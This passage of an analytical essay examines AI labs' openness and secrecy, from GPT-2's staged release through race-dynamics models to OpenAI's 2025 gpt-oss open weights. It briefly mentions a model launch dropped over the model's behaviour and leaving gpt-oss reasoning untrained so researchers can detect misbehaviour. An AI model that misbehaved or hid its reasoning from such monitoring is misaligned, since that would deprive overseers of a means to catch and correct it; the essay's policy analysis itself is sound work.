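At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the stages, and Synced (2019) reported the last one on 5 November.

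| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the model released | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A paper and code to run the model |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes of GPT-2, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a model agreement for sharing unreleased systems |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

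Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI let four outside research groups study the versions it had not yet made public. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and found that it could produce propaganda for each ideology. A team at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. According to OpenAI, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version already public scored 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model, an early example of judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available.

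By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich who had replicated the model, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their version that month, partly to show that it could be done.

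These copies fit the idea of a Goldilocks zone well. Skilled people with access to computers, including students, could reproduce GPT-2 from the paper, so withholding the weights kept the full model only from people who needed to download it. Solaiman and colleagues similarly wrote that staged release would mainly affect attackers with low or middling ability. They also admitted that secrecy would no longer work, because OpenAI had already described the model and released a smaller one.

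OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 on websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate. It found people discussing how they might misuse the model, but only a few explicit plans and no direct misuse. They seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the first announcement, and reported that the discussion had declined by mid-May. This looks like a small attention hazard, since forum users began to talk about possible abuses after OpenAI publicised a list of them, though the talk seems to have led to no misuse.

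In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full GPT-2 model, while acknowledging that it could not know of every threat. Governments and sophisticated criminals are the attackers most able to misuse a language model and the hardest to observe, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Its monitoring is therefore decent evidence about misuse by amateurs but weak evidence about misuse by these more capable attackers.

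The delay did less for defenders than OpenAI had hoped. Its detection program recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9 per cent or more. The gap matters because people write most of the text online. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, and a detector classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It will flag 9,500 machine posts but also 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flags will be false. At 99.9 per cent, it would flag 9,990 machine posts and only 990 human ones.

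### What critics and defenders made of GPT-2

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard (2019) wrote that academics who study language had reacted mostly negatively. Critics claimed that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract publicity. Six months later, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that researchers were still divided, with some seeing a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

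The charge that OpenAI issued its warning for publicity is hard to test, because the warning got a lot of attention but would have done so even if it were sincere. OpenAI later admitted that it had found little misuse, which counts against the charge because the admission made the original warning look less impressive.

Other critics accepted the danger but still favoured release. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said they did carry dangers, and that researchers therefore needed the tools in order to build defences. Gokaslan compared GPT-2 to software flaws, which researchers often keep private for only about a month, and thought OpenAI's delay was too long.

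Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that both sides had borrowed their reasoning from computer security. OpenAI had called its own policy "responsible disclosure", the term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. A software maker uses the delay to write a patch, but no patch could fix people's willingness to believe what they read. This weakens Gokaslan's comparison, since there was no reason to expect the same timetable. It also weakens OpenAI's case for waiting, because it is unclear what would have been fixed during the wait.

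*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in the online AI magazine *The Gradient*, defended the decision on more general grounds. It argued that considering how people might misuse a model before releasing it was the only sustainable way for the research to progress. On this view, the delay was worthwhile even if GPT-2 was not very dangerous, because laboratories needed practice before they built a model that was.

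OpenAI later described its handling of GPT-2 as an example of caution "disproportionate to their apparent power", meaning the power of the systems of the day, in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company had once imagined AGI as a sudden event to practice for. It by then expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and expected to learn from each how to make the next one safe.

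Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2019 report, objected in March 2025. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported his accusation, and Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety* gave more of his reasoning. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually and shared what it learned at each stage, just as its current approach recommends, and that security experts had appreciated the care.

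Brundage was defending his own work, but the dates support him on the main point. From May onwards, OpenAI did release the model in stages and learn from each one. The company's later description better fits February, when it released only the smallest version and had not yet announced any stages. Neither account shows that OpenAI's fear in February was unreasonable. It didn't know how people would use the model, and a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never appears. GPT-2 does show that a published paper can let others rebuild a model within months, at least when the model is cheap enough for students to train.

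### The cost to outsiders

When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details, the Canadian blogger Stephen Downes, commenting on Vincent's article, wrote that nobody could really know whether the model was honest, reliable or safe, or even whether OpenAI had obtained its training data legally. This slightly overstates the problem, since people with access can test a model's answers. But tests cover only the questions people think to ask, which is why critics like Schmidt wanted to know about the training data.

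With GPT-2, OpenAI had compromised by withholding the training dataset but publishing a list of the 1,000 websites that contributed most to it, so that others could study how the sources affected the model's biases. The list included news sites, blogs and eBay. Such a list helps a rival somewhat, but much less than the data would, and it hardly helps a spammer at all. OpenAI published nothing comparable for GPT-4.

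Outside reviewers can also catch weak reasoning about safety, but only if they see more than a company's conclusion. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed a section of a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic considered the dangers of AI doing its own research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

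In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic made a more confident statement in the public version than in the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

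The report omitted Anthropic's uncertainty about whether the speedup was slightly below or slightly above twofold. It is hard to see how that could have been an information hazard. Disclosing it would not have shown rivals how to achieve a speedup of either size, but it would have let the public know that the company might be closer to its own warning threshold than the report suggested.

Anthropic had a stronger reason for secrecy in November, when METR published its own study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Details of how to make AI improve AI could be among the most dangerous information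 in the field. They would also be among the most valuable to a competitor, so the stated reason covers hazards to both the public and Anthropic.

The arrangement with METR preserved some scrutiny. METR saw the evidence and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. It could also tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers have to rely on its choice among them without being able to check it. It is reasonable to limit readers in this way to protect a dangerous method, provided that somebody independent decides what is dangerous, but here Anthropic held the right to redact.

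OpenAI has also been selective about what it discloses about GPT-6 Astra. When Stratechery asked about the model's size and architecture, Brockman declined to discuss "internal details and architectures", but said that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most of the computing in AI. That figure indicates the scale of the effort but not the total computing used, which also depends on how fast the chips are, how fully OpenAI used them and for how long. Competitors can use it to estimate roughly what they must spend, which arguably makes it more useful to them than to anyone worried about safety.

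When a company treats much of its information as sensitive, staff who work with outside evaluators can end up in a difficult position. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, while the researchers accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

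### What the hazard argument covers

The case for secrecy is strongest for details that someone could use to do great harm and that defenders do not need. A working method for making a model better at designing pathogens is a clear example. OpenAI's researchers made such a model from gpt-oss to measure the danger, and they could report its scores without releasing it. Details of software flaws belong in this group only until someone fixes the flaws.

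Training methods for the most capable models are a harder case. If Sutskever was right about where AI was going, publishing a method for building a dangerous model is dangerous only to the extent that it reaches people who can afford to use it and could not have worked it out themselves. Few criminals have enough money, and the strongest laboratories may soon discover the method on their own. Publication would most help well-funded developers slightly behind the leaders. Whether helping them is dangerous depends on how careful they are and how they respond to being behind, so the risk has more to do with races between laboratories than with misuse.

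The hazard argument offers little reason to hide how a model works if the model is below any dangerous threshold, as GPT-4 was by Sutskever's own account. A company may still want to protect its investment, as other companies do, but then it should call the information a trade secret.

A company mostly can't keep general ideas secret once it sells a product based on them. OpenAI could have hidden the promise of large language models only by not launching ChatGPT or GPT-4, and it had strong commercial reasons to launch both.

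The argument is weakest for information that lets outsiders judge a model, such as a description of its training data, the results of safety tests, known failures and how confident the developer is in its own estimates. OpenAI accepted much of this in its charter. Some safety findings can also serve as instructions for attackers. For example, publishing the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer fixed the safeguards. But a developer can usually publish how often the safeguards failed and share the prompts privately with an evaluator.

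## Whether secrecy slows or worsens a race

Publishing a training method would mostly help well-funded developers who are slightly behind the leaders. That could be dangerous even if none of them means any harm, because a leader with rivals close behind may cut safety work to finish first. This pressure, known as race dynamics, gives OpenAI a possible defence of secrecy that doesn't depend on the risk of criminal misuse. A developer that keeps its methods private may keep its lead, which would give it time to be careful. But secrecy can also make rivals suspicious of each other, which gives them a reason to hurry, and a company may use its lead for something other than safety.

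### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

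A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival's safe win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's founders, who feared in 2017 that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, presumably had an enmity close to 1 towards DeepMind.

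Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what it can expect from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, or s(1 − e) on average. The rival therefore holds back as long as

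s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, and safety can't exceed 1, so it chooses

s = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. A leader can be safer if it is further ahead, or if its rival minds losing less.

### How openness affects the lead and enmity

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader publishes its methods and this halves its lead to 0.1, its safety falls to 0.2. If openness also builds enough goodwill to halve enmity to 0.25, safety returns to 0.4. Openness makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity proportionally more than it reduces the lead, and we can't tell from the model alone whether it does.

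Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, along with merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. They do not estimate how much goodwill sharing would create or how much of its lead a team would lose by sharing.

A leader can sometimes publish without becoming less safe. With a lead of 0.7 and an enmity of 0.5, it is completely safe and would remain so after giving up 0.2 of its lead. This suggests that openness reduces safety least for a developer far ahead of its rivals, though such a developer also has the most to lose commercially.

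Developers can also reduce enmity without publishing anything technical. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a promise by AI firms to give away much of any extremely large profits they make. Rivals who believed such a promise would have less to fear from losing. This supports OpenAI's use of "open" to mean sharing the benefits of AI, but only if the sharing is large and hard to cancel, so a free chatbot would do little to reassure a rival.

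The calculation assumes that the rival takes no more risk than it has reason to. A rival that took no precautions would have a score equal to its capability, and the leader could beat it only by keeping its own safety below its lead, which in the example means at most 0.2. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger against a reckless rival, because goodwill between the teams can't make up for a lost lead.

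In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed with an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a team that is far behind has less reason to take risks, because it would need to take enormous ones to win. Participants in an experiment have much less at stake than companies do, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that a large lead will make rivals give up.

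### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In their model, teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Conditions | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
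|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), skill matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), skill matters less (µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both cases, the danger is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. Without that knowledge, a team can't tell when cutting precautions would decide the race. Knowing that a rival is just behind gives it a clear reason to cut them. But once teams know their own capabilities, telling them about each other's can reduce the danger if both µ and enmity are low, as in the second row.

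The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams. Under the conditions in the second row, if every team knows the others' capabilities, it rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five. Publication could therefore do harm by helping new developers join the race, which gives some support to the charitable reading of OpenAI's 2022 plan against Stability AI.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it published the system's test scores but not the methods used to build it. On a test of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, compared with 75.2 per cent for Google's system, the best until then. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored in around the top tenth of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in around the bottom tenth. Google could see how far behind it was without learning how to catch up. In the race model's terms, OpenAI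 gave its rivals the kind of information that tends to make a race more dangerous and withheld technical details that might have reduced enmity if shared.

That probably judges the scores too harshly. Rivals could have bought access to GPT-4 and measured OpenAI's lead themselves, and the percentages in the table are averages over many possible leads. If OpenAI's lead was large, publishing it might have done no harm according to the model, although the experiment on falling behind gives some reason to doubt this.

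### Short-run and long-run effects

The model covers a single contest, but a laboratory can change how much it shares over time. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered the short-run and long-run effects of openness separately. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas.

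Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness would be good in the short run. Software costs very little to copy, so releasing it lets more people use the latest techniques. A rule forcing every company to publish might slow research, because firms would earn less from their discoveries and might invest less in making them. But a laboratory that chooses to share more than its commercial interest requires, as OpenAI said it would in 2015, probably speeds up progress. Bostrom expected faster progress to do more good than harm in the near term.

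Bostrom's long-run worry was about the period just before superintelligent AI arrives. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. The leader may then be unable to pause. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is working. A team that stops to do this work may lose its lead to a less careful one. It may also lose its lead if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With enough developers near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

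Bostrom also saw long-run benefits in openness. It makes it less likely that a small group will keep the gains from AI for itself, which Musk gave as a reason for founding OpenAI. It also lets outsiders work on safety. They may be especially useful there because a developer gets plenty of objective feedback about its AI's capabilities but less about its safety, where it can more easily fool itself.

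He still thought a closer race would probably increase the risk of a catastrophe that ended humanity's future. This risk matters most to someone who gives future generations the same weight as people alive today. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to favour openness, because those people might live to benefit if AI came sooner, and because a small share of an enormous gain would be far better for them than nothing. So people who agree about the effects of openness can still disagree about whether it is a mistake.

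Bostrom's conclusions also depend on what a developer shares. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, its conduct was fairly close to what he favoured for the late stages of a race.

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment | What OpenAI did by the launch of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the short run, but could tighten the race once advanced AI is near | Withheld the model's design and training method, but released code for evaluating models |
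| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if sharing them doesn't reveal too much else | Published a long document on GPT-4's risks and safeguards |
| Capabilities | Mixed, because disclosure helps society prepare but may intensify the race | Published test scores |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust | Published its charter and Altman's essay on AGI |

The resemblance doesn't show that OpenAI was following this reasoning, since Sutskever said in his Stanford talk that OpenAI had closed its models because of competition, not safety. On Bostrom's analysis, the main question about GPT-4 is whether OpenAI closed its research too early, when advanced AI was still far off.

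### Starting open and closing later

Bostrom pointed out that if advanced AI is a long way off, anything a laboratory publishes now will probably have spread by the final stage anyway. A laboratory could therefore publish at first, gain the short-run benefits, and stop when the race became dangerous. Sutskever had proposed much the same in his January 2016 email.

On Bostrom's argument, OpenAI's early openness was probably not a mistake, at least if its leaders thought AGI was decades away. But in July 2017 Sutskever thought it might come within six to eight years. Ideas from that year could still help rivals over such a short period, so the argument is weaker for anyone who shared his timetable.

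Bostrom also identified a drawback of being able to close later. One reason for openness is to reassure others that they will share in the benefits of advanced AI, but a laboratory that can stop sharing at the critical moment has guaranteed them nothing. In the worked example, openness had to halve enmity to make up for the lost lead. A temporary policy of publishing seems unlikely to reduce enmity that much once rivals realise it is temporary.

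CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says promises are more convincing when they are "costly signals", meaning statements or actions that would make the sender lose something, such as money or reputation, if it backed down. A public commitment to have models tested is one example. Releasing weights is even harder to take back. That permanence makes a release both believable and dangerous, so a developer can't easily get the trust without the risk.

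OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter said the typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the model, this would mean very little enmity towards a careful rival. But the charter left OpenAI to decide which projects were careful enough, and said OpenAI would work out the details case by case, so a rival could hardly rely on the promise.

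### GPT-4's delay and ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it the following March. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, which covers the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI spent six months before the launch studying the model's dangers and making it safer, partly because it was concerned about racing. OpenAI feared that a race would lower safety standards, spread bad habits among developers and bring powerful AI sooner. It called these dangers "acceleration risk."

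This is good evidence that OpenAI used part of its lead to work on safety. It had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4, including help with planning attacks, and trained the model to refuse many harmful requests. In most cases, it found the final version much safer than an early one, though some safeguards remained easy to break. The delay also helped OpenAI commercially, since part of the work made the model more helpful and less likely to invent facts, which customers wanted. Still, a company that cared only about sales could have launched sooner and fixed the problems later.

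OpenAI also hired forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked them how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI didn't wait, and it called its forecasting methods experimental. It deserves some credit for publishing a prediction that made its decision look worse.

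OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without revealing its methods. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported in February that ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing consumer app in history and had sent Google and the Chinese company Baidu "scrambling to build and release their own rivals".

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He said that Google's version still had many issues and that people would not yet have accepted it from Google. This suggests that ChatGPT may have brought the chatbot's launch forward by only a few months.

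The effect on investment and ambition was probably larger. Three years later, Goldman reported, OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion. She also described Google's embarrassments, including an AI search feature that told people to eat glue and rocks. Those errors could be a sign that companies were hurrying, but Google might have made them anyway. They were also much less serious than the disasters in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

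ChatGPT probably did more to speed up the race than GPT-4's delay did to slow it. The delay held back one model for about half a year, while ChatGPT changed what large companies thought they had to build. Rivals saw ChatGPT at once but learned about the safety work on GPT-4 only after it was over, so OpenAI's caution could not reassure them while they were deciding how fast to move. In OpenAI's favour, ChatGPT gave governments and the public an early look at what was coming, a benefit Bostrom saw in openness about capabilities.

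OpenAI may later have become less patient about safety testing. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online reference page, quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had given safety testers "just a few days" for work that once took weeks or months. The theory of races predicts shorter testing periods. But the account is second-hand, and faster tools might explain some of the change.

### How long a lead lasts

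Google's experience supports the claim that a leader can lose its position by publishing its research. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern large language models, and published it openly in 2017. OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. Goldman writes that Google was broadly considered the leader in AI research until ChatGPT appeared, and then had to race to catch up. But publication was not the only cause, because Google had its own chatbot and was slower to release it.

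OpenAI kept its methods private from GPT-4 onwards and still lost much of its lead. In December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put more resources into improving ChatGPT. ChatGPT still had more users, but Altman was responding to a rival that had caught up without OpenAI's help. Goldman reports that he postponed other projects, including advertising, and she doesn't mention any cut to safety work. Keeping papers private also doesn't stop researchers from taking what they know to another company, and Goldman reports that dozens of top OpenAI researchers had left for Meta and for Murati's new company, Thinking Machines.

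By spring 2026 the leading closed models had nearly equal capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single capability score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 158.2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was two months older, scored 156.6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2. These differences are well within the margin of error. The race model is concerned with the leader's advantage over its nearest rival, and by Epoch's score OpenAI had almost none.

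Secrecy seems to have delayed developers of open-weight models for somewhat longer. In its latest overall estimate, published on 29 May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026, scored above OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025.

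Epoch AI measured the gap in time by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averages four months by this measure, and six if the open-weight model has to score higher than the best model of that earlier date.

The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a separate analysis of 17 tests, put them 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The gap may also be larger because closed developers don't always release their best models. The most recent estimate for hacking ability in Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, is 6 to 7 months, from October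 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives a similar range of 4 to 7 months, based on work by the British government's AI institute.

These figures don't isolate the effect of secrecy, since open-weight developers may also be behind because they have less computing power. The gap might have been smaller if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published everything, but nobody can test this. Closed companies also benefit from being able to study every open-weight model without sharing anything in return. The gap averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and had grown slightly by 2026, but the change is too small to show much about the effect of secrecy. The analysis of 17 tests found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and Altman began to reconsider OpenAI's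 approach.

Keeping methods secret also fails to protect some of a model's capabilities. If a company sells access to a closed model, rivals can put many questions to it and train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argued that unauthorised distillation helps Chinese developers remain "an even faster follower".

The measured gap is short compared with the time that safety work might take. If a closed developer paused for the six months in Bostrom's example while everyone else carried on, open-weight models would reach its level after about four months on Epoch AI's main estimate, and its closed rivals would probably pass it sooner. Shorter delays are easier for a developer to accept. OpenAI dropped its planned October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

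## The turn back towards open weights in 2025 and 2026

By January 2025 OpenAI had gone more than five years without releasing the weights of a language model, while DeepSeek was giving away R1, a cheap and capable model that reasons in writing before it answers. That month Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history, and in August the company released two open-weight models. In 2026 it joined a campaign against restricting such models but kept its own best models closed.

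### Altman's answer on Reddit

On 31 January 2025, Altman and five other OpenAI leaders answered questions from the public on Reddit. One user asked, "Would you consider releasing some model weights, and publishing some research?" (eWeek, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*). Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it and added, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He said OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, but that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that it was not the company's highest priority (Willison, 2025).

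The question covered both releasing weights and publishing research, but reports of the exchange often mention only one. Willison presents the answer as being about weights, while the news agency story in Fortune describes a question about publishing research. Altman's "yes" covered both, but he then spoke only of "open source", the same loose term that Sutskever had used with The Verge. It is therefore unclear whether Altman thought OpenAI had been wrong to withhold its models, its methods or both.

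Altman was also speaking for himself on Reddit, where he said "I personally" and mentioned that colleagues disagreed. In his 2023 footnote he had written "We now believe", as though for the whole company. His Reddit answer is therefore good evidence of his view that day but weak evidence of any company decision.

Another participant asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans. Altman called R1 "a very good model" and said OpenAI would produce better models, but would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". He did not say that DeepSeek had changed his mind about openness. Still, R1 weakened two reasons for keeping models closed. A company loses less business by giving away a model if customers can already download a similar one from a rival. Releasing the model also adds less risk, since criminals can already download the rival's.

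At the same time, OpenAI was complaining that others were taking too much from it. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, reported signs that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on the answers of o1, one of OpenAI's closed models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had to work closely with the US government to protect its most capable models from adversaries and competitors. If DeepSeek did distill o1 this way, keeping the model's weights private had not fully protected it.

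### What OpenAI released in August 2025

Altman announced on 31 March 2025 that OpenAI would release an open model within months. The company had just raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, so financial pressure is unlikely to have driven the decision.

People in the industry gave Goldman commercial reasons for the change. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the software company Databricks, pointed out that some customers could not use OpenAI's online service. A bank may not want customer data to leave its computers, and a manufacturer may want AI inside factory machines with no internet connection. An open-weight model would let OpenAI serve them. But Rao thought OpenAI could not release a model that competed with the ones it sold, and expected it to choose one that was big but not too big.

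OpenAI was still warning about openness as it prepared to release the model. On the day of the announcement, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the United States needed a balance between open and closed models. He argued that open models would spread "democratic AI", while closed ones had safeguards that prevented misuse and protected America's strategic advantage. Rao thought OpenAI was "talking out of both sides". That seems a little harsh, because a company can consistently favour releasing some models and withholding others. But Lehane did not say how to decide which models to release.

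On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which handle only text. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) explains how OpenAI reduced the computing and memory needed to run them. Each layer of the larger model contains 128 "experts", or small sub-networks, four of which process each token. The model therefore uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, about 4 per cent. OpenAI also compressed the weights so that the model fits in the memory of a single 80-gigabyte chip. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes, as much as many laptops have.

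OpenAI reported that the larger gpt-oss model performed nearly as well as its closed model o4-mini on the main reasoning tests. It also disclosed more about gpt-oss than it had about GPT-4.

| | GPT-4, March 2023 | gpt-oss, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Private | Free to download, alter and sell under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Size and design | Withheld | Published, including the number of layers and experts |
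| Training data | Withheld | Described as mostly English text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge |
| Training method | Withheld | Outlined, with few details |

The company also released its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, along with code for running the models and some example tools. It did not release the training data or enough about the method for others to repeat the work. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, concluded that OpenAI was keeping its "crown jewels".

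The industry analyst Dylan Patel argued before the launch that OpenAI deliberately built the models from publicly known parts, so that it could release something useful without giving away trade secrets. OpenAI, however, said it had trained them with its most advanced techniques. Both accounts may be largely right, because people who download the weights can see a model's design but cannot easily work out how OpenAI trained it. That would explain how the company could release weights and still keep its research secret.

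OpenAI had not trained the released models to make their written reasoning look acceptable, and it hoped outside safety researchers would use that reasoning to develop ways of catching misbehaviour. It also offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems. Sutskever had seen merit in this kind of outside study in 2023.

### Why OpenAI released gpt-oss

At the launch, Altman said he wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible". He also said he was excited for the world to build on open AI "created in the United States, based on democratic values". Brockman called open models "complementary" to OpenAI's other products. OpenAI said open models would help smaller organisations and poorer countries that could not afford closed ones.

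Altman spoke more directly about competition soon afterwards. He said that if OpenAI had not released the models, the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models". *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China* (Buntz, 2025) dates this remark to a dinner with reporters in San Francisco on 14 August. In NDTV's version, taken from CNBC, he added, "That was a factor in our decision, for sure." He said it was not the only factor, but it "loomed large".

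This resembles his 2022 plan to release a model before Stability AI did. Both times he wanted to give away a model weaker than OpenAI's best, partly to limit a rival's influence. In 2025, though, he gave the reason in public, and he could present it as a national interest as well as a commercial one. OpenAI had also run the worst-case risk study by Wallace and colleagues, so safety was a factor in the decision even if it was not the original motive. A bad result could presumably have stopped the release.

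Goldman reports that OpenAI declined to publish comparisons of gpt-oss with Chinese rivals on general tests and left them to others, although its own safety study had compared the models on biology.

If the aim was to stop developers from relying on Chinese open models, it has not succeeded. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models handling the most text there had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and cost-conscious developers may be overrepresented on it. But Chinese open-weight models also led in quality, according to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), which said that more than 20 of them were better than the best Western one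 until two American releases that October.

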